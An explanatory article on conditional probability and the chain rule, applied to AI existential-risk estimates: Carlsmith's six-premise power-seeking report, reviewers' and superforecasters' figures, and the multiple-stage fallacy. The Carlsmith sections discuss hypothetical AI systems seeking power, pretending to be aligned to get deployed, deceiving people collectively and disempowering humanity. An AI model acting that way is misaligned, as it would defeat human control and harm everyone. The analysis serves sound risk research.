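# Conditional probability in estimates of existential risk from AI

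## What a conditional probability is and how a chain of them multiplies

The conditional probability P(A|B), read "the probability of A given B", is the probability of A assuming that B is true. Paseau (2025) introduces the idea in *Probability and Philosophy* with the roll of a fair die. The probability of a six is 1/6, but given that the roll is a multiple of three, it is 1/2, because only three and six are possible.

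Estimates of existential risk from AI depend heavily on conditional probabilities. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Some forecasters break the question into stages and multiply the probabilities of the stages, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does with six premises in a report on power-seeking AI. Others give a single figure under a condition, such as the probability of catastrophe given that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives by 2070. The mathematics behind both approaches is simple but easy to misapply.

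### Zooming in

The standard formula is

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Conditional probability* (2016), a page written for the explanatory website Arbital, describe this as "zooming in" on the cases where B holds and asking how many of them are also cases of A. Their example is a bag of ten objects:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 2 |
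| Round | 3 | 4 |

Someone reaches in and feels a round object. Seven of the ten objects are round and three of those seven are red, so P(red|round) = 3/7. If she instead sees that the object is blue but can't tell its shape, six of the ten objects are blue and two of those six are square, so P(square|blue) = 2/6 = 1/3.

Swapping the two sides of the bar changes the question. P(round|red) zooms in on the four red objects, three of which are round, and so equals 3/4, where P(red|round) was 3/7. Yudkowsky and Soares also give the point to Sherlock Holmes. A detective has found a red hair at the scene of a murder and wants to convict the red-haired Miss Scarlet, because she would almost certainly have left such a hair: P(red hair|Scarlet) = 99%. Holmes replies that a conviction needs P(Scarlet|red hair), and that other people in the city have red hair too. Bayes' theorem converts one quantity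 into the other:

P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B).

For the bag, this gives 3/4 × 4/10 ÷ 7/10 = 3/7. The conversion uses the unconditional probabilities of both events, and the detective had considered neither.

### The chain rule

Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(B) turns it into a rule for a joint probability, the probability that two or more things are all true:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B).

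The events can be taken in whichever order is convenient. The chance of drawing a red round object is 7/10 × 3/7 = 3/10 if we start with shape, and 4/10 × 3/4 = 3/10 if we start with colour.

To reach three stages, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same rule to it and C. The joint probability of all three is P(A and B) × P(C|A and B). Replacing the first factor by P(A) × P(B|A) gives the form in Weisstein, in *Conditional Probability*, an entry in the reference work MathWorld:

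P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Repeating the step gives the chain rule for any number of stages:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × P(A₃|A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ|A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

In the chain rule, each stage's probability is conditional on all the earlier stages, not just the one before. The first factor is P(A₁), the second is P(A₁ and A₂)/P(A₁), and the third is P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃)/P(A₁ and A₂). When the factors are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator until only the joint probability remains. The rule is therefore an identity, and it holds however strongly the stages depend on one another.

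Multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities works whether or not the events are independent. Two events are independent when P(A|B) = P(A), according to Lancaster University's notes *Conditional Probability*, in which case one can drop the conditions and multiply the plain probabilities. Colour and shape in the bag are not quite independent. Multiplying P(red) by P(round) gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which is too low, since 3 objects in 10 are red and round. The same method gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for red squares, which is higher than the true figure of 0.10.

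The error can grow with more stages. If you draw three objects from the bag without putting any back, each draw considered alone has a 3/10 chance of producing a square, and multiplying those three chances gives 0.027. But after a first square, only two of the nine remaining objects are squares, and after a second, only one of eight, so the chance of three squares is 3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8, or about 0.008. Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* gives an example of the same dependence, using an urn of three white balls and seven black. The second ball is black with probability 7/10, but with probability 7/9 given that the first was white.

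The shortcut can also give an answer that is far too low. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on prediction markets, Dynomight imagines a trick coin that someone thinks has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each toss, considered alone, has a 59% chance of heads, so multiplying the separate probabilities for ten tosses gives about 0.005, or 0.5%. The correct probability of ten heads is 59%, because the first head shows that the coin always lands heads, which makes every later factor in the chain equal to 1. Stages in a forecast may resemble these tosses, since whatever would make an early stage come true is often evidence about the later ones. A forecaster who ignores that evidence will set the later probabilities too low and get too small a product, even though multiplying them is correct.

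### One route and the whole outcome

A correct chain gives the probability that its stages all come true. The outcome at the end of the chain may have other ways of happening, and the law of total probability adds them up. Take a set of cases B₁, B₂ and so on, of which exactly one must hold. Then

P(A) = P(B₁) × P(A|B₁) + P(B₂) × P(A|B₂) + …

*Subjective Probability* (Jeffrey, 2004) gives an example in which someone draws a ball blindly from one of two urns, with odds of 2:1 that the urn is the second. Three quarters of the balls in the first urn and half of those in the second are black. The probability of drawing a black ball is therefore 1/3 × 3/4 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 7/12.

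Suppose a forecaster had considered only the second urn. "The ball comes from urn 2, and it is black" is a two-stage chain with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. This is correct for that route, but it is less than the 7/12 probability of drawing black because a black ball can also come from the first urn. A chain's product is therefore a lower bound on the probability of the outcome. The bound holds generally because, by Jeffrey's implication rule, a hypothesis cannot be more probable than one it implies. Intelligent life on Mars implies life on Mars, so anyone who gives life on Mars a probability of 1/10 can give intelligent life there no more than that. Likewise, "every stage came true, and the last was a catastrophe" implies "there was a catastrophe". Writers on AI risk often call an outcome conjunctive if it needs all of several things to happen, as a single route does, and disjunctive if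 it needs only one of them, as an outcome with many routes does.

The gap depends on how probable the omitted routes are. Michael Titelbaum, in a chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), describes a woman who holds three of the hundred tickets in a fair lottery. Her sister holds another, and the woman is 50% confident that her sister would share the winnings. Her own tickets give her a 0.03 chance of benefiting, and her sister's ticket adds half of 0.01, for a total of 0.035. The bound of 0.03 is close to the total probability here, but in Jeffrey's urns the bound is little more than half of the total.

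The bound limits what the same person can consistently believe about the outcome. If her estimates for the stages are too high, the true risk may well be below their product. A conditional probability by itself is not a lower bound. For example, P(black|urn 1) is 3/4, which is more than the overall probability of black, 7/12. To get a lower bound from an estimate of catastrophe given AGI by some date, one has to multiply it by the probability of AGI by that date.

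### What the numbers mean when nothing can be counted

Possible futures for AI cannot be counted like objects in a bag, so the probabilities in a risk estimate are credences, or degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A person's conditional credence in A given B is her confidence in A when she sets aside her actual opinion of B and temporarily adds B to what she takes to be true. Titelbaum points out that she can do this even if she thinks B is unlikely.

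Jeffrey identifies a person's credence in A with the price she thinks fair for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. Her conditional credence in A given B is the price she thinks fair for a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true and nothing if B is true and A is false. If B is false, the bet is called off and the ticket's price is refunded. If she thinks 30 cents is a fair price for this second ticket, her odds on A given B are 3:7, however likely she thinks B is.

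The called-off bet also explains why credences should obey the multiplication rule. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in B and prices the conditional ticket at 50 cents. Two ordinary tickets together give the same payoffs, one that pays $1 if A and B are both true and one that pays 50 cents if B is false. The second is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 cents to her, so the first must be worth the remaining 20 cents, which is 0.4 × 50, as the rule requires. If she prices the first ticket at 10 cents instead, a bookmaker can sell her the conditional ticket for 50 cents, buy the other two from her for 40, and keep 10 cents whatever happens.

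This is a Dutch book argument, named after the term for a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The obvious objection is that she could decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several objections of this kind, including that the sure loss need never actually happen. Jeffrey treats the talk of losses as a way to dramatise the underlying problem, which is that she puts two values on the same goods under two descriptions. He considers that inconsistent even if she never bets. He also concedes that a ticket on past life on Mars is a poor investment, since its owner may die before anyone learns the truth. A ticket on human extinction is a worse one, because a winner could never collect. The betting interpretation defines what a credence in extinction means and how it should fit with the person's other credences, but it doesn't provide a market that could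 test it.

Forecasting sites run something close to the called-off bet on questions that do get settled. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* describes a question on whether Alphabet's market value would decline. The community's forecast was 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share and 44% if it did not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true, so the other forecast is never tested.

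A person can also have a conditional credence without having a credence in the condition. Jeffrey's example is a coin that may or may not be tossed. Most people will give heads a probability of 1/2 given a toss, without having a probability in mind for the toss itself. He concludes that the ratio formula connects conditional and unconditional probabilities but does not define conditional probability. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the formula is inadequate even as an analysis of the concept. Someone may therefore reasonably hold a view about the probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 without having a number for AGI by 2070, but she needs both to calculate an unconditional risk.

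P(A|B) is a different quantity from the probability that "if B, then A" is true. On the simplest reading of "if", the sentence is false only when B is true and A is not. For the bag, "if the object is round, it is red" is then false only for the four blue round objects, so its probability is 6/10, while P(red|round) is 3/7. A result that David Lewis published in 1976 rules out more elaborate readings. If P(A|B) were the probability of an ordinary "if" sentence, a few lines of algebra would show that P(A|B) = P(A) for any A and B, so nothing would ever be evidence for anything else.

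### Conditioning and causing

A conditional probability can be high even when B has no influence on A. Rain is likely given a low barometer reading, but setting the needle to low does not cause rain. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) explains this example with the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes P(A|B) for the probability of A when one observes that B is true, and P(A|do(B)) for its probability when someone intervenes to make B true. The two probabilities can differ greatly. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through an extreme case, in which a hidden cause occurs with probability p and produces both X and Y whenever it occurs. Observing X makes Y certain, but forcing X to happen does not affect the hidden cause, so the probability of Y stays at p.

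The probability of A given B can differ from the probability of A if someone brings B about, even when B does cause A. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* (2024), by the blogger philh, gives the example of a law that might raise sales of a certain shoe. The chance of high sales is 5% without the law, and the law would raise it to either 8% or 10%, each equally likely. The president commissions a study and will sign the law only if the 10% figure is right. The probability of high sales given that the president signs is therefore 10%. If the president signed without the study, it would be 9%, the average of 8% and 10%. The two differ because, with the study, the signature is evidence that the law has the larger effect.

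An estimate of the probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 applies only to futures in which AGI has arrived by then. It also reflects whatever else is likely to be true of those futures, such as easier technical problems or heavier investment. The estimate alone therefore doesn't show how much the risk would change if someone deliberately sped up or delayed AGI, which is a causal question.

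## Carlsmith's six premises and the numbers that reviewers gave them

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the risk, by 2070, of a catastrophe in which people build power-seeking AI systems and permanently lose control of them. It multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith wrote the report as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

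Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems he calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to represent what the system would gain from having power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Assuming | Probability | Running product |
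|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | – | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 1 | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 1–2 | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some APS systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 1–3 | 65% | 13.5% |
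| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith does not argue for the first number in the report. He took it from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy research and expert opinion, and he invites readers with different forecasts to substitute theirs. The premise requires only that APS systems be feasible, not that anyone build them.

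Carlsmith gives 80% to the premise that there will be strong incentives to build AI systems with planning and strategic awareness. He expects many valuable tasks to need these properties, or at least to go much better with them. Training might also produce them as by-products. He uses "incentives" broadly, so if people want tables and can make only flammable ones, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. The remaining 20% mostly covers a future in which collections of specialised systems do the work and nothing plans strategically.

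Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building an APS system that would not seek power in unintended ways with that of building one that would, but that still looks attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that avoids such power-seeking on every input, because machine learning selects for measurable behaviour without directly controlling a system's objectives. But developers may need only a system that behaves well on the inputs it will actually meet, and he thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve that. A dangerous system might look attractive by pretending to be aligned, though Carlsmith considers this a fairly specific behaviour that developers will probably be looking for. Even without deception, overconfidence or competition could lead people to deploy a dangerous system because it is so useful. He gives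 the premise a probability of 40%.

Carlsmith puts the chance of failures costing over $1 trillion at 65% if the first three premises hold, because developers would then probably be building dangerous systems that at least some people are tempted to use. He expects less responsible developers to go first and others to feel pressure to follow. Such failures are made less likely by smaller, earlier accidents that might prompt a response, limits on what the systems can do, and everyone's strong interest in avoiding losses that large. Without assuming the first three premises, the chance of such failures by this route is only 13.5% on his numbers.

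A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but Carlsmith sees a very big difference between damage on that scale and the disempowerment of everyone. Governments might respond with recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems. These could fail if capabilities advance too quickly, or if safety costs so much that cautious developers fall behind careless ones. He puts the probability that damage on that scale would escalate to disempowerment at 40%.

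Carlsmith gives the last premise 95%, though he says he hasn't thought about it very much. It would be false if the AI systems went on to create a good future, for instance because all sufficiently intelligent minds converge on the right values, but he doubts that they would.

On these numbers, there is a 95% chance that at least one premise is false. About 35 of those 95 percentage points come from APS systems not being feasible in time, 13 from weak incentives to build them, 31 from alignment not being as hard as the argument requires, and 15 from failures that either don't happen or don't grow into disempowerment. The possibility that disempowerment would not be an existential catastrophe accounts for less than one point.

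### How firm is the 5%?

Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for the premises, and the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations were salient to him. The product of six probabilities is very sensitive to changes in them. If each premise has a probability of 32%, the product is about 0.1%, and raising each to 86% brings it to about 40%.

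The 5% is also a lower bound because, as the previous section explained, a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or accidentally deploy a system that didn't look attractive to deploy. A system that doesn't qualify as APS might also seek power. Carlsmith would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for such cases. This addition doesn't cover catastrophes without misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which the wrong people gain too much power through AI.

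More generally, the whole scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, which may have distorted his judgement. He tried to allow for both points in his numbers, but only hazily.

To check whether the number of premises was affecting the answer, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three:

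1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 (65%).
2. Given that, alignment is much harder than building a misaligned system that looks attractive to deploy (35%).
3. Given both, misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is again about 5%. The middle figure is 35% rather than 40% because it is no longer conditional on strong incentives. By the law of total probability, 35% = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15%, so Carlsmith's numbers imply a 15% chance that alignment is this difficult if the incentives are weak.

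The two versions are slightly inconsistent. Whenever all six premises are true, the three premises of the shorter version are also true, so the shorter version can't have a lower probability. But before rounding, its probability is 4.6%, and the longer version's is 5.1%. Raising the 20% to 23% would fix this, and Carlsmith regards such small differences as noise. A more serious limitation is that he wrote the shorter version after getting used to thinking in terms of the longer one, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

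In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't specify in the note which premises' probabilities had changed.

Carlsmith's newest public estimate is from November 2025, when he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gives no end date or premises for this figure and doesn't restrict it to power-seeking systems, so it doesn't directly update his 5% estimate.

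The six numbers are therefore Carlsmith's estimates as of April 2021. The 65% for feasibility is the easiest to update. A reader who now regards APS systems by 2070 as certain and keeps the other five numbers gets 7.9%. But the other numbers may need to change too, because one of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about alignment was that fifty years is a long time to make progress on it.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

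Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on the report and give their own probabilities, and collected the answers in a public spreadsheet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, gave the highest overall figure. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he used the three-premise version and gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought 77% was a bit low. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest figure, 0.00002%.

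The table compares them with Carlsmith and six other reviewers: the philosopher David Wallace, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

| | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | $1 trillion failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
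| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
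| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The overall figures are the reviewers' own and need not equal the products of their rows, as Kokotajlo's does not.

Aschenbrenner's overall figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's, but the two gave the same probabilities for incentives, alignment difficulty and trillion-dollar failures. Aschenbrenner's estimates for the other three premises are lower, by factors of 2.6 for feasibility, 2 for disempowerment and 1.9 for catastrophe. He expected APS systems to take longer. He thought that people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless progress was explosive or many systems deceived them together for a long time. He also thought that if correction failed, the systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong and might even be better than ours.

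Garfinkel reached almost the same overall figure as Aschenbrenner, but he was much less worried about alignment, because he found it plausible that developers could easily select for systems that don't seek power. Wallace and the anonymous engineer differed even more in their reasoning, though both ended at 2%. Wallace doubted that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, while the engineer expected people to build them and to respond to warning signs before any trillion-dollar failure. If it became certain that APS systems were feasible, Wallace's numbers would imply a risk of about 17%, or slightly less after the final premise, for which he gave no figure, while the engineer's estimate would rise only to 2.5%.

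The product of Thorstad's probabilities is less than 1/200,000 of Carlsmith's. Most of the difference comes from his estimates for alignment difficulty, which is lower by a factor of 400, and disempowerment, which is lower by a factor of 80. He wanted a more positive argument that capable agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, and he doubted that disempowerment would be permanent.

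Soares and Carlsmith also disagree mainly about what happens once APS systems are feasible. In the three-premise versions of their estimates, Soares's probabilities are higher by a factor of 1.3 on feasibility, 2.7 on alignment difficulty and 4.75 on the final step. One reason for the difference on the final step is that Soares expects AI abilities to jump as the quality of a system's thinking improves. In his view, a system that gets 90% of the way to understanding how to build dangerous nanomachines doesn't get 90% of their effect, so there may be little warning between a harmless system and one that could kill everyone.

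Carlsmith replied that aeroplanes also have a sharp threshold between flying and not flying, yet the first ones were poor and improved gradually. He found another of Soares's examples more persuasive, that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours by six-year-olds cannot. The question matters because Carlsmith's 40% estimate for disempowerment depends on people seeing smaller failures in time to respond.

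The reviewers' numbers are comparable only if the reviewers mean the same thing by each premise. Soares said he was using his own, broader concept of a dangerous AI system instead of Carlsmith's. Carlsmith also acknowledges that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. The columns are most useful for finding which premise two people should discuss, and some differences may disappear when they do.

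### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions. It classed ten of them as AI experts. Open Philanthropy supported the review through a $231,000 contract. In September 2022 the forecasters worked alone on a survey very similar to the one the earlier reviewers had completed. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and where other superforecasters joined in. The final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares them with Carlsmith's own.

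| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Superforecasters ÷ Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 65% | 80% | 1.23 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.13 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 1.45 |
| $1 trillion failures | 65% | 25% | 0.38 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.125 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Overall, as stated | 5% | 1% | 0.2 |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and those estimates together double their product relative to his. They were less worried about the last three, and their estimate for disempowerment alone lowers the product by a factor of eight. The products of the first four premises are similar, at 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. The two sides disagree mainly about what follows a trillion-dollar failure. Carlsmith's estimates imply a 38% probability (0.40 × 0.95) that such a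 failure would lead to existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2% (0.05 × 0.40).

The six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' overall median was 1%. A product of medians generally differs from the median of the products. Suppose Ann gives two stages 90% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 90%, and Cara gives both 10%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each stage is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. If Cara had given both stages 90%, the medians would multiply to 81%, while the median product would still be 9%. The forecaster in the middle on one stage may be far from the middle on another, so the medians can form a set of estimates that no forecaster gave.

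In September 2022, twenty of the superforecasters gave a number for every premise. Multiplying each person's six numbers and then taking the median gives about 0.14%, whereas the medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.9%. Multiplying the medians would therefore have overstated the typical forecaster's product by a factor of about six. Forecasters also estimated the overall probability separately, and some gave a figure that differed from their own product. The stated 1% is therefore the better summary of the group's view of the outcome, and the six medians are more useful for seeing where the group differs from Carlsmith.

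Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly in response. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how much to defer to their numbers alone on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. He already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did, so the result did not surprise him much. He accepts that it was still some evidence against his view, since higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in it.

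Carlsmith weakens the first of these reasons in a footnote, where he suggests that forecasting skill may lie largely in how much weight someone gives to each consideration, which is hard to set out in writing. If so, a forecaster could be right without having a persuasive argument, and the fact that the reviews did not persuade Carlsmith would be a poor guide to how far he should defer to the reviewers.

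He has a further reason for not deferring to the superforecasters on the last premise. Whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question, and a good record of predicting events doesn't settle it. But disagreement on this premise explains only a small part of the gap. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%, a tenth of his 5%. Most of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about whether people could stop AI systems from taking control after a very costly failure.

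## Nate Silver's Trump forecast and the dispute over multiplying stages

In August 2015 the American election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. These were the crowded early contest, the scrutiny that would follow it, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which multiplies to about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. With two left, the same estimates implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

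Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the Arbital page on conditional probability, used the forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number. He said he had never used this style of reasoning and advised others not to. If he is right, Carlsmith's 5% and other estimates of AI risk built the same way are probably too low.

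Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the stages is valid because the chain rule is an identity. A staged estimate can therefore be too low only if some of its probabilities are too low or the chain omits another route to the outcome. Yudkowsky blames forecasters for updating too little on the assumption that earlier stages happened, omitting other routes, and giving every stage a middling probability.

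### What one forecast can prove

Trump's nomination counts against Silver's 2% figure but does not refute it, since an event with that probability should happen about one time in fifty. Someone who had thought 2% and 20% equally plausible should favour 20% by ten to one after the nomination. But that calculation assumes that nobody picked the example for its outcome, and Yudkowsky wrote about this forecast because it was going wrong. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. A staged forecast that gave either of them 2% would have looked accurate, and nobody would have written about it.

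The gap between 25% and 74% is more informative because it concerns only the last two stages. But Silver's 50% figures for those stages had to cover every way Trump might get through the first four, including narrowly, while the market price reflected how he actually did. Correcting only the last two stages also leaves the forecast low, at 4.6% (6.25% for the first four stages times 74%).

Silver's own explanation of the error, as Morris reports it, was that he based the 2% on "subjective odds" instead of a statistical model, because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers little data. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argues that the data were good enough and that Silver went beyond them, since the polls had long pointed to Trump. If so, Silver might have got a poor answer even without multiplying stages. Silver later suggested that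 he should have started from 10–12%, but Wang doubts that he would have revised the number if Trump had lost.

Silver didn't apply his stages mechanically either. In early January 2016, before anyone had voted, he gave Trump a 12% or 13% chance. Multiplying the four stages from Iowa onwards, at 50% each, would have given at most 6.25%.

### Learning too little from the earlier stages

Yudkowsky mainly complains that forecasters don't fully condition on the earlier stages. He suspects that Silver imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when only a much stronger candidate would have got that far. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* gives one reason the later stages became easier. By January 2016, Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to favour him.

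Stages can also be linked when none of them affects the next, as with the trick coin in the first section. Suppose a forecaster considers two worldviews equally likely. Each of four stages has a 90% chance of happening if the first worldview is right and a 30% chance if the second is right, and under either worldview the stages are independent. Each stage then has an overall probability of 60%, and multiplying the four together gives 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

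But the first stage is three times as likely on the first worldview as on the second. If it comes true, her credence in the first worldview should rise from 50% to 75%, and the probability of the second stage becomes 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. Each success raises the next number further:

| Stage | Credence in the first worldview beforehand | Probability of the stage | Running product | Running product at 60% each |
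|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% | 22% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% | 13% |

The correct answer is 33%, which is also the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴. With six stages, the correct answer would be 27% and the shortcut would give 5%, so the error grows with the length of the chain.

Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this will update too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. If the forecaster in the example raises her later estimates by only half as much as she should, her four estimates are 60%, 67.5%, 72% and 74%, which multiply to 22%.

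The post most harshly criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps going well. For instance, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society able to scan it would probably have cheap computers. He agreed that it is hard to imagine having watched a series of surprising successes, and took this as a reason to trust such predictions less.

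An anonymous commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how a careful forecaster could check each step against the ones before it and still miss a connection between them. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make almost all of the later failures less likely too. A forecaster could easily overlook this because Kaufman's list had no step for the industry's success.

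Soares makes the same argument about AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* If the first one or two stages of a surprising story come true, he expects that some underlying force is making the later ones likely too. Carlsmith agreed in his replies and suggested that this force might be very fast AI progress, the world's general incompetence at handling problems, or Yudkowsky being right about AI. He thought the last was the best candidate for linking some of his premises. The difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when AGI arrives or how well society responds, but several correct predictions by a pessimist would be a reason to trust the rest.

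Carlsmith proposes fixing this by making the common factor a premise. If Trump's chances depended mostly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should first estimate the probability that he was, then his chances if he was and if he wasn't. This is the same calculation as the one with the two worldviews. The method works only for common factors that someone has thought of.

### Leaving out other routes

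Because a chain gives only a lower bound, the full probability has a second term:

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) + P(at least one false) × P(catastrophe | at least one false).

For Carlsmith, the total is 5.1% plus 94.9% of the unknown probability of catastrophe when at least one of his premises is false. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases, which implies that the unknown probability is only 1% or 2%. If it were 5.4%, his 5.1% estimate would double. Small changes in this probability matter because his numbers put nearly all futures in this group.

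Carlsmith defended his low figure in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He argued that almost any catastrophe of the kind he was estimating would involve enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity, and so would satisfy his last three premises. The premises most likely to fail in such a catastrophe are strong incentives and difficult alignment, and he doubted that cases without them made up more than half of the risk. Even if they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

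The omitted term gets larger if the question covers every kind of AI catastrophe. Lifland, one of the reviewers, gave 30% for Carlsmith's six premises and 35–40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment alongside misaligned systems. They also describe people gradually handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back, which could happen without any acute disaster and so without Carlsmith's trillion-dollar failure. They argue that blocking a necessary step reduces the risk from one pathway, but that the overall risk can't be judged without examining the alternative pathways and any shared vulnerabilities. They don't estimate a probability for any route.

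Some chains of stages do cover nearly all the probability of the outcome. Kaufman considered other ways for cryonics to succeed and found none that mattered. He put physical revival, without a simulation, at under 0.1% because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. Yudkowsky also didn't think omitted routes played a critical part in Silver's error.

### Middling numbers

People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so multiplying many stages together can give an answer that is far too low. Suppose the right probability of some outcome is 90% and someone divides it into 24 stages. The stages then have to average about 99.6%. A forecaster who is uncomfortable going above 95% for any stage will get at most 29%.

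Soares's rule of thumb is that if someone tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n stages, the product will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected this effect. He argues that if a set of conditional probabilities is good, splitting the stages further shouldn't lower the answer. Yudkowsky adds that people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this error. The market's 74% for Trump required something like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded rash without a market to support them. A motivated sceptic can also lower the estimate by adding more stages.

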